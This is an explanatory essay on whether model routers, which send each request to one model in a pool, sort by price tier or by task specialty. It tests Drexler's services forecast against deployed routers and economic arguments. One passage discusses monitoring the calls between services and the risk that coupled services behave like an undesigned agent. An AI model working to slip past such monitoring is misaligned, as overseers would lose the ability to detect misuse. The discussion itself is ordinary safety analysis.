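# Model routing as evidence about specialized AI services: price tiers or task specialties?

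## The prediction of specialized AI services, and what a model router does

A model router is software that chooses which AI model answers each request. Companies that offer language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, often run several of them, and a router saves the user from choosing. It might send a request for a recipe to a small, cheap model and a request to find a bug in a long program to a large, expensive one. The models a router can choose from are called its pool. *RouteJudge* (2026) summarizes the aim as a better trade-off among answer quality, cost, delay and whatever else the task requires.

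Routers bear on an older argument about what advanced AI will look like. Eric Drexler predicted in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that it would take the form of many specialized services. Earlier writers had mostly expected a single general agent. A router with a pool of models behind it could be a small version of what Drexler predicted, depending on which models the pool holds. Some pools hold specialist models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) developers have tuned for one domain or kind of task. A router over these is fairly direct evidence for the prediction. More often the pool holds general models, which can handle almost any text task and differ mainly in size, price and speed. In that case, the router may show only that sellers offer cheaper and more expensive models.

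### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler started from what AI developers were producing at the time, which was systems that translate text, recognize faces or steer cars. Each performs a task for a client, either a person or another program, and he called that a service. An AI service in this sense is a system that performs a bounded kind of task, whatever model lies underneath. He reasoned that as AI takes over more of the work of AI research, developers can produce new services faster and for more kinds of task, until the services cover nearly everything anyone wants done. He named this end state comprehensive AI services. He was arguing against the idea of an "AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent", a single system that can do everything, pursues goals in the world and improves by rewriting itself.

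In this account, general intelligence is a property of the whole set of services, and no single service needs it. Drexler argues that people use the term to mean an open-ended ability to acquire new capabilities, which a set of services has if one of the services is developing new ones. This general capacity, he wrote, "is not itself a thing or an agent", and he concluded that a broad, extensible and integrated set of services would already be general artificial intelligence. A service that only translates could still be far better than any human translator by drawing on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology.

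In Section 38 of his report, Drexler argues, mostly from the division of labor, that we should expect broad systems to consist of narrower ones. An industrial firm employs organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. It would gain little by merging their work, since most of what each needs to know is of no use to the others. People can also learn loosely connected subjects separately and at the same time, and Drexler expected much the same of machines. A person or system coordinating the specialists needs only a limited share of their knowledge.

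His most striking example from AI is a 2017 translation system with a "mixture of experts" design. A managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The small networks share one design, but in training they come to specialize in different features of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning those specialties. The system is good evidence that dividing labor helps, but weaker evidence for separate services, because the experts are parts of one network and nobody can buy one on its own.

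Section 38 predicts diminishing returns from attempts to stretch one system across the full range of human knowledge, and later events can test this claim more directly than any other in the section. Drexler wrote that generality is "a challenge, not a default", and that services as different as theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy would be, or readily could be, substantially distinct systems. General models cast doubt on this expectation, and he returned to it in 2023, after large language models had arrived. The claim that people will encounter AI as a range of bounded services is easier to defend, but a company can build any number of such services on one general model. Routers are useful mainly as evidence of whether the underlying systems are distinct.

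### Tiling task-space

If ability is spread across many systems, something has to send each task to the right one. Drexler treated this coordination as another service, and in section 39, on "tiling task-space", he proposed doing it with techniques already common in deep learning.

Deep-learning systems represent an image, a sentence or a product as a vector, a list of tens to thousands of numbers, and training arranges these vectors so that similar things lie close together. The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors *q* and *k* it is

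cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way and, in spaces of many dimensions, lies close to 0 for two vectors picked at random. The proposal was to place tasks and services in one such space. A service then covers a region, like a tile on a floor. Broad services are large tiles, narrow ones are small, and a bare patch marks a kind of task that no service can yet perform. To match a task, the system computes its vector (the query), compares it with a stored vector for each service (the key) and calls the service whose key lies nearest. Developers would train both sets of vectors jointly, so that distance in the space predicts how well a service will do. Drexler thought this practical at scale. A search method of the time could already return a hundred near neighbors from more than ten million vectors within milliseconds, and the Chinese retailer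 Alibaba was using it to recommend products.

This scheme nearly describes a router, but it also includes matches that developers fix in advance. For tasks that no existing service could handle, Drexler imagined slower, more expensive services that would train a new model on demand. An ordinary router can't do this, so it picks a model from its pool even if none suits the task.

Drexler also listed what the vectors would have to encode. Most of the list concerns subject matter, such as vision or language, a face or an animal, a city street or a Martian landscape, but it ends with practical conditions, including "large model or small? low or high latency?" Choosing by size was therefore part of the scheme from the start. But a router that considers only size uses little of the scheme, and it fits poorly with another of his arguments. He argued that good matching makes it less urgent to broaden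 individual models, since narrow models can together cover the range of tasks. If every model in the pool already covers that range, matching does little except save money.

### What a router does with one request

Suppose someone asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable. A typical router first turns the text into a vector of the kind just described. It then estimates, for each model in the pool, how good the answer would be and what it would cost, and sends the request to the model with the best balance. One simple way to write this is that, for a request *x*, the router picks the model *m* with the highest value of

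*q*ₘ(*x*) − *λ* *c*ₘ(*x*),

where *q* is the estimated quality, *c* the estimated cost and *λ* the amount of quality the operator would give up to save a dollar. *R2-Router* (2026) describes earlier routers in roughly these terms, with one estimate of quality and one of cost for each model, and adds a refinement. Its router also sets a limit on the length of the answer, because a powerful model under orders to be brief can be cheap. In the paper's tests this gave comparable quality at a quarter to a fifth of the cost.

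The estimates of quality come from records of past performance. UniRoute, a design summarized in *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026), groups sample requests with similar vectors into clusters and records each model's error rate in every cluster. When a new request falls into a cluster, the router weighs the models' error rates there against their prices. Another design, CSCR, gives each model a vector and picks the model whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the request's, with an adjustment for cost. This is very nearly the lookup in section 39. *Federate the Router* (2026) points out that cluster and neighbor methods also let a new model join the pool without retraining from scratch, since the operator can update the records. Compiling the records is expensive, however, because someone has to run every candidate model on every sample request and score all the answers, as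 *LLMRouter* (2026) notes.

The rule is simpler with only two models. According to *VDAR-Router* (2026), early work mostly chose between a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one, on the idea that requests differ in how much capability they need. The router estimates the chance that the strong model would give the better answer, and uses that model when the chance passes a threshold. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) analyzes this rule and cites a finding that routers trained on one pair of models also work on new pairs without retraining, though less well the more the new pair's pattern of quality gaps differs from the original pair's. This would be expected if such a router has mostly learned which requests are hard. A cascade tries the cheap model first, without a prediction, and calls the strong one only if the first answer looks doubtful.

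A router's mechanism alone therefore doesn't show whether it matches requests to models by subject or by difficulty. The same nearest-neighbor search can send a legal question to a legal model or a hard question to a big one. *VDAR-Router*, for example, looks up similar past requests, much as section 39 describes, but it first puts the difficulty of each request into words and compares those descriptions.

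### Why the difference matters for safety

Much of Drexler's case for services was about safety, and it relied on each service having a limited range of abilities. A developer who optimizes a system hard for one task, and accounts for the cost of computing, removes abilities that the task does not need. An efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, wrote that a superhuman translator would in the end be a translation app, and that nobody could ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket. Dividing work into services also lets overseers monitor the calls between them. If a system that organizes food production starts calling on services for synthesizing neurotoxins, the pattern of calls could trigger a warning. A series of general models, each larger and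 more expensive than the last, offers little of this protection, because every model can attempt every task. A router changes how often people use the top model but not what that model can do, and the log of calls would mostly show how hard the requests were, which would not help much in detecting someone who was trying to make a poison.

Drexler did not think services were inherently safe. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, expected that people could use advanced services to build dangerous agents, and worried that coupled services might together start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. Alexander raised a different objection, that many tasks seem to need general intelligence. A system learning to plan a defense against nuclear attack would have few past examples to train on, and people who do such work rely on common sense from thousands of unrelated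 domains. Alexander reports the reply that a system with that breadth could still be a service rather than an agent. That may be true, but narrow ability would no longer be a safeguard, so safety would depend heavily on how firmly the task itself is bounded.

### Price tiers and task specialties

A price tier is a level in a range of models where a higher price buys more ability on nearly every task. A task specialty is an advantage on some tasks with no advantage, or a disadvantage, on others. Economists have long drawn a very similar distinction between vertical and horizontal differentiation. *Vertical product differentiation* (1991) defines products as vertically differentiated if all consumers would choose the same one at equal prices. Products are horizontally differentiated if consumers would rank them differently at equal prices. Schmutzler (2025), in *Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton*,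 compares the two textbook models. In Hotelling's 1929 model, customers live along a line with a firm at each end, and each customer prefers the nearer firm. In Shaked and Sutton's 1982 model, everyone agrees which product is better but people differ in how much they would pay for the improvement, so some buy the worse product when it is cheaper.

Studies of language models already use both terms. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) uses a seller's range of language models as an example of vertical differentiation. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, argues from usage data that the models also differ horizontally, and Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also find both kinds of difference. These findings are about buyers' choices. For routing, with kinds of request in place of buyers, the equivalent question is whether the same model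 would be the best choice for every kind of request if all models cost the same.

An invented example makes this concrete. A firm receives equal numbers of coding requests and legal requests, and can buy either of two pools.

| Pool | Model | Price per 1,000 requests | Code answered correctly | Law answered correctly | Whole workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Small | $1 | 70% | 80% | 75% |
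| Ladder | Large | $10 | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Specialist | Code model | $3 | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Specialist | Law model | $3 | 60% | 92% | 76% |

In the ladder case, moving a thousand coding requests from the small model to the large one costs $9 more and yields 200 more correct answers, or 4.5 cents per extra correct answer. For legal requests, the same $9 yields only 120 more, or 7.5 cents each. A firm that values a correct answer at 6 cents should therefore send code to the large model and law to the small one, which gets it 85% correct answers at $5.50 per thousand requests. Anyone who saw only the router's log would see all the code going to one model and all the law to the other, and might well mistake them for specialists in coding and law. In fact the large model is better at both, though its lead is smaller in law. If price is ignored, all requests go to the large model and 91% of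 the answers are correct, the same as without a router.

In the specialist pool, the best single model (the one with the highest score over the whole workload) is the law model, at 76%. A router that sends each request to the matching specialist scores 91% at the same cost of $3 per thousand. This 15-point gain would be the same if both models were free.

The test is whether routing still helps when price is ignored, which means setting *λ* to zero in the formula for the router's choice and comparing the result with the best single model. If routing still does better, some models in the pool have task specialties. If the gain disappears, the router was sorting requests into price tiers, even if its log divides neatly by subject. The test misses a model that beats its rival on code and only equals it on law. That model has a specialty by the definition above, but a firm could use it for everything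 and lose nothing.

Real pools can mix tiers and specialties. Schmutzler splits a product's value into a quality that everyone agrees on and a style that people judge differently. Differentiation is horizontal only when the disagreement over style is large enough to reverse the agreed ranking for some buyers. Similarly, if a smaller model has a particular strength in law, a router that ignores price will send it legal questions only if that strength outweighs the larger model's general lead.

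Some evidence suggests that the models in actual pools do not simply rank from weakest to strongest. *LLMRouter* reports that learned routers did better than the strongest fixed choice of a single model, because they sent smaller models many requests that the largest model got wrong. It is harder to tell how much of this reflects task specialties, because a weaker model will get some requests right that a stronger one misses even when the stronger one is better at every kind of task. The routing gap, which is the lead of a router with perfect hindsight over the best single model, counts those requests too.

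## What deployed routers choose between

Companies that offer routers usually publish which models are in the pool and what the customer can adjust. These details partly show what a router is for, even if nobody has measured its gains. General models with a single setting for quality against cost suggest price tiers, while specialist models with rules that name their tasks suggest task specialties. The routers that the big cloud companies sell mostly fit price tiers. The clearest exception was a chat service from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, but it stopped sorting requests by subject within a year.

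### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is a platform for businesses that build software on AI models, and its router chooses from an unusually large pool of models. The router's catalog page, Microsoft's *model-router*, listed 43 models in November 2026: 24 from OpenAI, ten Claude models from Anthropic, three Grok models from xAI, two each from the DeepSeek and GLM series, one Llama and one Kimi.

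No name on the list refers to a domain such as law, medicine or programming. The descriptive words in the names, such as mini, nano, Flash and fast, mostly indicate size or speed. The total also overstates the variety, because many entries are successive versions of the same product, including five releases of Claude Opus. A customer who accepts only the defaults gets at most 33 of the 43. The router cannot select a Claude model until the customer has deployed that model separately, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28*.

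Customers can restrict the pool to a subset of models, and they choose one of three modes. Cost mode favors cheaper models, with slightly worse answers to complex prompts. Quality mode picks the best model for each prompt regardless of cost, and Balanced, the default, weighs quality against cost. *Architecting Cost-Aware LLM Workloads with Model Router in Microsoft Foundry*, by a Microsoft employee (syarlagadda, 2026), gives rough estimates that Balanced should stay within about 1 to 2% of the top model's quality and Cost within about 5 to 6%. The modes amount to three values of *λ* in the formula for a router's choice, and *λ* is zero in Quality mode.

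Microsoft explains the router's choice mainly in terms of difficulty. The router analyzes the whole request, including earlier turns and any tool definitions, to determine what the user wants and how hard it is. Prompts that any capable model can handle go to fast, cheap models. Prompts that need deeper reasoning or complicated tool use go to frontier models, the most capable on the market, which are worth their higher price for such work. Microsoft stresses that difficulty varies within a subject, with some coding questions and some summaries much harder than others. Its chart of one trial run groups the models into tiers, with the smallest taking most of the traffic in Cost mode and frontier models taking most of it in Quality mode. For specialized workloads, Microsoft advises customers to bypass the router and call a chosen model directly.

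When Microsoft mentions subjects, it tends to use them to indicate how much quality matters. According to InfoQ, it recommends Quality mode for legal review and medical summaries, and Cost mode for simple questions and high-volume classification. A law firm that followed this advice would send its legal work to the top tier of models, not to a legal model.

Microsoft has also described the router in a way that fits task specialties. According to Microsoft's *About Model Router*, which dates from when the pool had 18 models, the router sends coding requests to models with strong logical reasoning and creative work to models with better prose. syarlagadda lists the type of task among the things the router analyzes. These descriptions may well be accurate, because the pool contains the best models of several rival companies, which could easily have different strengths, and a router that picks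 the best model for each prompt would exploit them. But neither source gives figures. As the earlier example of coding and legal requests showed, a router over price tiers can also send code to one model and prose to another, since strong reasoning is much of what buyers of the expensive models pay for.

Quality mode ignores price, so if one model were best at everything, it would receive every request. The two descriptions of this mode don't quite agree. According to syarlagadda, it always uses the top model, but according to Microsoft's documentation, frontier and other high-capability models handle most of the traffic. Each response names the model that produced it, so customers could check their own logs to see whether requests are split by subject.

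The router also ignores two basic differences between its models. It accepts images, but only text affects which model it picks. And InfoQ reports that a prompt too long for some of the models succeeds only if the router happens to pick one with a large enough context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Microsoft advises planning for the smallest window in the pool or leaving out the models with small windows. A router meant to use each model for its strengths would presumably take differences like these into account first.

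In August 2026 Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family to its router's pool. It removed three GPT-5 series chat models and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had reached the end of their supported lives. Applications already running on the default settings got the new pool automatically, but customers who had chosen a subset of models got the new ones only if they added them.

Microsoft presented the automatic change as a convenience. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, objected that a stable interface does not guarantee stable behavior. A new model can change the style of answers, what the application refuses to do and how reliably it produces structured output. Swapping models automatically makes sense if they are close substitutes, because the remaining models can do the work of any that are removed. It would be riskier with specialists, since removing the only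 legal model would leave legal questions to models not trained for them. Microsoft evidently regards its models as close substitutes, but Panagiotidis's point is that they are not close enough for some applications.

### Amazon Bedrock and other tiered routers

Amazon's router is the purest case of choosing between price tiers. It opened for general use in April 2025 as part of Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to AI models. The customer picks any two models from one family, sets the criteria for choosing between them and names a fallback. For each request, the router predicts how well both models would do and uses the one most likely to give the desired response at the lowest cost. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing* advertises savings of up to 30% with no loss of accuracy.

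The eleven eligible models are the same ones that AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available* (2025) announced: four Claude models, five of Meta's Llama models and two of Amazon's Nova models. Models within a family differ mostly in size and age. A customer might pair Nova Lite with Nova Pro, or a Llama model of 8 billion parameters with one of 70 billion. Because both models must come from the same family, the router can never choose between models from different companies. Task specialties among general models would be most likely to show up in comparisons between companies.

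Software that customers run themselves often follows the same pattern. LiteLLM, a program that sits between an application and the companies that supply its models, assigns each request to a tier. It then adjusts for prompt length and images, which Microsoft's router does not account for. If a prompt comes close to the limit of a model's context window, LiteLLM moves it up to a tier that can hold it. An optional setting moves requests with images up to the nearest tier that can read them. LiteLLM thus treats the ability to read images, which is a difference in kind between models, as a feature of the higher tiers.

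Intel's Inference Router is more flexible. According to Intel's *Release Notes* (2026), operators can write rules based on a message's content, tool calls, length or complexity score, and a small model can classify the user's latest message. An operator could therefore route messages by subject. But the two policies included with the software, Balanced and CostFirst, trade off quality against price.

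### ChatGPT's router, 2025 to 2026

The router that reached the most people was the one OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025, together with GPT-5. GPT-5 was a group of models, some weaker and cheaper and others stronger and more expensive, as Goldman (2025) explains in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Many users took it for a single model. OpenAI's technical documentation named a main model, a "thinking" model that reasons at length before it answers, smaller versions of both, and a professional version of the thinking model. The router switched to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it. OpenAI intended it to replace a menu of models that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess".

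Users disliked losing control, and some missed the older models. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the main earlier model, for paying users. It also added a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking so that people could overrule the router, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported.

Most companies sell routers as a way to save money, but ChatGPT's router raised OpenAI's costs. A business that would otherwise send everything to a large model saves money whenever a router picks a small one. Nearly all free ChatGPT users had already been using the cheap model, so the router could only move them to a more expensive one. Altman said soon after the launch that the share of users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan.

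On December 11, 2025, OpenAI withdrew automatic switching from free users and from subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model of its series, unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI said they preferred the standard chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, adds that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasizes the savings. None of these explanations concerns which subjects the models were good at.

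Paying users kept the router for another nine months, though OpenAI made it less prominent. By March 2026 the Auto function was an option inside a settings menu, according to The Decoder. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a single model would now give both quick answers and deeper reasoning to subscribers to Plus and the more expensive Pro plan, with a slider to set how much thought goes into each answer. That removed much of the reason for having a router. Free users would get a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a button for harder questions. On September 14, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro as well (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

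Since October 2026, a user's subscription has largely determined which model they get. Free and Go users chat with GPT-6 Luna and most paying users with GPT-6 Sol, while the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. These are price tiers, and they no longer need a router because users choose a plan and then choose how long the model should think. Business customers may be an exception. The September notice covers only Plus and Pro, and in mid-2026 OpenAI still offered enterprises an Auto setting, which administrators could redirect to a smaller reasoning model that used no credits.

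One part of ChatGPT's routing did depend on subject. When a user showed signs of psychological distress, the router passed the conversation to a reasoning model, because OpenAI had found that it responded better. Free users lost this in December 2025, when OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on its safety tests. For Plus and Pro subscribers, OpenAI retired all automatic switching except for safety purposes. The only automatic switching these subscribers still have therefore seems to depend on what a conversation is about, and little on its difficulty.

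### Routers that sort by subject

Tran, Paracha and colleagues (2025) write in *Arch-Router* that the most common approach in routing research is to trade performance against cost. Their router instead follows policies that users write in ordinary language. Each policy describes a domain, such as finance, or an action, such as summarizing, and users assign a preferred model to each one. Arch-Router, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the conversation and the list of policies and picks the policy that fits best. A lookup then finds the model assigned to that policy. If a request is too vague to match an action, the router can fall back on the domain. Users can replace a model by editing the list.

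In tests on four sets of conversations, Arch-Router scored 93.2% on a combined measure of accuracy, slightly ahead of the best large commercial model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 92.8%. The score measures how often the router found the right policy, not whether the model attached to that policy gave a better answer than another model would have. Tran and colleagues deliberately leave that judgment to the user, arguing that benchmarks miss matters of taste such as tone and style. Arch-Router therefore shows that software can accurately sort requests by subject, but the task specialties are its users' assumptions.

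HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat service, made this router available to the public in October 2025 under the name Omni. It chose from more than 100 open models, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face launches Omni Chat, an AI router for open source models*. A member of the HuggingChat team, victor, gave four examples in the launch post. Omni sent a request for help choosing between two jobs to DeepSeek-R1 and a request for a mystery story to Kimi K2, both general models. It sent a request for a piece of web software to Qwen3-Coder and a sentence for translation into French to Command A Translate, which are specialist models tuned for coding and translation. Of all the routers in public use, Omni came closest to what Drexler described in section 39, although it matched tasks to models using written descriptions rather than vectors.

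Hugging Face's *Chat UI*, the guide to the software behind the service, still described Arch-Router in December 2025. By mid-2026 Hugging Face had replaced it with a short set of rules, described in its *LLM Router*. If the user attaches an image, the request takes the image route. If the user has connected outside tools, it takes the tool-use route. Everything else takes the default route. In the sample configuration, Kimi K2.6 handles both the default route and tool use, and a vision model handles images. Operators can assign other models, but the software recognizes only these three routes, so the mystery story, the web software and the French translation would now all go to the same model.

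The vLLM Semantic Router also began by sorting requests by subject, then moved away from relying on it. It is a companion to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and its operator supplies the pool of models. The first version, in September 2025, gave each request a fixed domain label. Even that version used the label to choose between a fast path and a slower reasoning path, so subject was a stand-in for difficulty. vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026) reports that real traffic soon showed the limits of this approach. A domain label contains no information about privacy, language, the tools a request needs, or whether a cheap model is currently overloaded.

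The developers replaced the labels with a system in which operators write policies that use many signals, including domain. In July 2026 they proposed packaging groups of models so that each group appears to an application as a single model. Of their five example groups, one minimizes delay, one minimizes cost while keeping quality above a floor, and one maximizes quality within a budget. The other two add checks, one for unsupported statements and one for security and privacy problems. None of the five is designed for a particular subject. The developers expect groups to contain specialists, but the customer's options look much like Microsoft's three modes with safeguards added.

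AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with a variety of models, lets users write all the rules that decide which model gets each message. AnythingLLM's *Model Router* suggests two main reasons to do this: to save money by sending only hard messages to expensive models, and to match topics such as math, code, translation and law with the models that handle them best. As with Arch-Router, a user's rules are evidence of what that user believes about the models.

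### Fixed roles for different models

Some products assign models to kinds of work in advance. The most prominent is Computer, which the AI search company Perplexity launched in February 2026 for subscribers paying $200 a month. According to VentureBeat, it splits a user's goal into subtasks and passes each to the model that Perplexity considers best suited. It had 19 models at launch. Fortune (2026) lists the main assignments: Claude Opus 4.6 for coding and for coordinating the other models, Google's Gemini for in-depth research, Nano Banana for images, Veo 3.1 for video, Grok for light tasks that need speed, and ChatGPT 5.2 for wide searches and for recalling details from long texts. Perplexity's executives concluded that models are specializing, Data Phoenix reports.

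The list is good evidence that a company can build a product around kinds of work, but some entries are better evidence than others of specialties among language models. Nano Banana and Veo are there because they produce images and video, which a text-only model can't do however expensive it is. Grok is there for its speed, which is closer to a tier. The other three, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, are general models from rival companies, and each could attempt the others' work. Perplexity evidently thought their strengths differed enough to justify using all three. Dividing work among them this way is the most direct claim of task specialties by any company with a large commercial product, though the list doesn't show how much worse one of the three would do alone.

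OpenAI makes similar divisions within its own range, and the user's choice of product determines which models are available. In August 2026, it tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and made it available only in ordinary chats. Codex, its coding tool, and Work, its product for longer office tasks, continued to use a different version of Sol. Within Codex, a service that scans software for security flaws can use a separate set of models, Daybreak Blue, which the rest of Codex does not offer. Laboratories must apply to use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. In voice conversations, a speech model talks with the user and can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. An inventory limited to routers would miss all of these arrangements, because no software chooses between the models request by request.

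### How many routers choose by price

The table covers the products that do choose between models automatically, with HuggingChat in both its forms.

| Router | Pool | What the customer sets | What it sorts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | 43 general models (November 2026) | Cost, Balanced or Quality; a subset of models | Difficulty; Microsoft also claims type of task |
| Amazon Bedrock | Two models of one family | The pair, the criteria and a fallback | Difficulty |
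| ChatGPT (August 2025 to September 2026 on Plus and Pro) | Fast and reasoning models from OpenAI | Auto, Fast or Thinking | Difficulty, and signs of distress |
| LiteLLM | The operator's models, in tiers | The tiers; whether images move a request up | Tier, then length and images |
| Intel Inference Router | The operator's models | Balanced, CostFirst or custom rules | Complexity and cost, unless the operator adds rules |
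| AnythingLLM | The user's models | Custom rules | Difficulty or subject, as the user decides |
| vLLM Semantic Router | The operator's models | Policies over many signals | Difficulty, subject and other signals |
| HuggingChat Omni, at launch | More than 100 open models, some of them specialists | Custom routes, for people running their own copy | Subject |
| HuggingChat Omni, mid-2026 | One main model for each of three routes, plus fallbacks | The models, for people running their own copy | Images and tools |
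| Perplexity Computer | 19 models, including image and video generators | The goal | Kind of work |

Counting HuggingChat once, five of the nine products sort mainly by difficulty or cost: Microsoft's, Amazon's, OpenAI's, LiteLLM's and Intel's. "Most routers choose by price" is therefore only narrowly true, and the count drops to four of eight without ChatGPT's router, which ordinary subscribers no longer have. The nine products are not a random sample, and the count ignores how much traffic each one carries. The phrase is also slightly imprecise, because these routers mostly estimate how hard a request is. Price comes in through a setting for how much quality to give up, which is none in Microsoft's Quality mode.

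Task specialization is less common in the pools of models than in the sorting rules. Five of the nine companies (Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Perplexity) choose the models themselves or limit the customer to a list. Of these, only Hugging Face gave examples of text requests going to language models tuned for a single kind of task, and its software no longer has a route for coding or translation.

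## The case that general models have become price tiers

Pools made up mostly of general models in different sizes are roughly what one would expect if a capable model costs a lot to train but very little to adapt to a new task. Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) that AI developers are in this situation. His post isn't about routers, and he agreed with much of Drexler's report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He thought the report's main omission was the general model, which he calls a foundation model. That omission was understandable, since the report came out two months before GPT-2, an early general language model.

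### Paying for general ability once

Drexler's report had given Barnett the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using the least computing power that would do the job. He allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. A commenter pointed out that section 21 of the report defends giving broad knowledge to systems with narrow jobs. Barnett replied that his point was about cost, and that different tasks can share most of the expense of automating them.

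Training a separate model from scratch for each task made sense when training runs were small, as they mostly were in 2018. It becomes very wasteful when adequate performance takes an enormous run, so developers train one model on a broad mix of data and then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a particular kind of work.

Barnett illustrates the saving with invented figures. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The two methods cost the same for one task. For ten tasks, training from scratch costs $10 trillion, while the general model costs $1.009 trillion, including the adaptations.

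Suppose a general model costs *F* and adapting it to each of *n* tasks costs *a*. If training from scratch costs *F* + *a* per task, sharing the general model saves (*n* − 1)*F*. The saving grows with every task, but it is large relative to the total cost only if *F* is large compared with *a*.

Barnett therefore expects automation to arrive more suddenly. A task worth $5 billion would never justify a trillion-dollar training run, but it would easily justify spending a billion dollars to adapt a general model, as would many other tasks at the same time. He says how sudden the change would be is debatable, since general ability itself grew gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

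He also expects few firms to supply the general models, because few can pay for the training, and he thinks a firm a hundredfold behind the leader in scale will have almost no customers. The models in Microsoft's pool do come from only seven developers. This concentration doesn't contradict Drexler, who, according to one commenter, could imagine all the services housed on one floor of the AI company DeepMind's building. Barnett agreed that the services prediction allows for concentrated development, but he claimed that general models make it nearly certain.

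### From cheap running costs to a ladder of sizes

Even if general models are economical, Barnett argues, the cost of running them gives developers a reason to use something else. A developer pays for training once, but every request uses computing time, and a larger model uses more of it. After adapting a model to a task, the developer will therefore want to shrink it as far as acceptable performance allows. Translation probably needs much less generality than a chief executive's job, which might reward more generality than any person has. Shrinking a model meant for the executive's job at all could therefore be a mistake.

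Taken literally, this predicts a separate shrunken model for each task, such as translation or summaries, and those would be specialist models. Barnett doesn't explain why price tiers would emerge instead, but an explanation follows from his reasoning about shared costs. Suppose a translation-only model would save a company $2 million a year in computing compared with a small general model, but would cost $5 million a year to build, test and update. The company should use the small general model. Companies that need summaries or sorted email may well face similar costs and savings, and one seller can serve them all with the same small model. The seller can then add a medium model and a large one for harder work.

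The result is a set of price tiers, and the router picks the cheapest model that can do the job. The mini and nano models in Microsoft's pool fit this pattern, as do Amazon's pairs of models from a single family. Specialist models should still appear, but mainly for very common tasks. With ten times the traffic, the translation model would still cost $5 million but would save $20 million a year.

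Drexler had expected the same cost pressure to keep services narrow. But when developers shrink a general model to sell to everyone, the smaller model can still attempt nearly every task, though it does most of them less well.

### Earlier objections, and Hanson's opposing forecast

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the services model with Drexler at length, made a version of the sharing argument in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (January 2019). He observed that people reuse most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, combining them in one system would probably be more efficient. It would be better still if that system could pick up new tasks quickly, without retraining. In Barnett's terms, Ngo was imagining that *a* would fall almost to zero, which is close to what happens when someone gives a chat model a new task in a written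 instruction.

Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service but the sort of general AI that people usually worry about. But Barnett, answering comments in 2023, called GPT-4 "just a bounded service" despite its generality.

Ngo also doubted that people could divide complex work into separate services. While writing his post, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He thought that combining services to do unfamiliar work would take a broad understanding of the world, whereas Drexler thought a coordinator could manage with a limited share of the specialists' knowledge. Current products partly support both views. Arch-Router is small and sorts requests well, but it does nothing else. Perplexity's Computer relies on a large general model to coordinate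 the others.

Even so, Ngo was sympathetic to part of the forecast. He thought AI services might well replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before anyone built a single superhuman system.

The economist Robin Hanson took Drexler's side. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) he described the dispute as one about the natural size of "lumps", meaning services that cover a wide set of tasks and would become much less efficient if split up. He compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms. Economists explain firm size partly by what a firm should make and what it should buy. A firm does better to make things that it must coordinate tightly with its main decisions, or that are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise small firms tend to be more efficient, so Hanson says most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become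 huge. He thought AI systems of very broad scope would likewise need a lot of internal structure.

Hanson was also skeptical that innovation is lumpy. Bergal (2019), reporting a conversation with him, describes lumpy innovation as progress through a few big improvements rather than a steady trickle. Barnett presents the general model as one such improvement, and as the opposite of what Hanson predicted.

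Hanson's reasoning about firms still explains much of this market. A small company can buy access to a general model under a simple contract, at a set price per unit of text, and sell a legal or medical service without training a model itself. But his reasoning is little help in predicting how many general models there will be, because that depends mostly on the fixed cost of training one. Many small firms could sell services that rely on the same handful of models.

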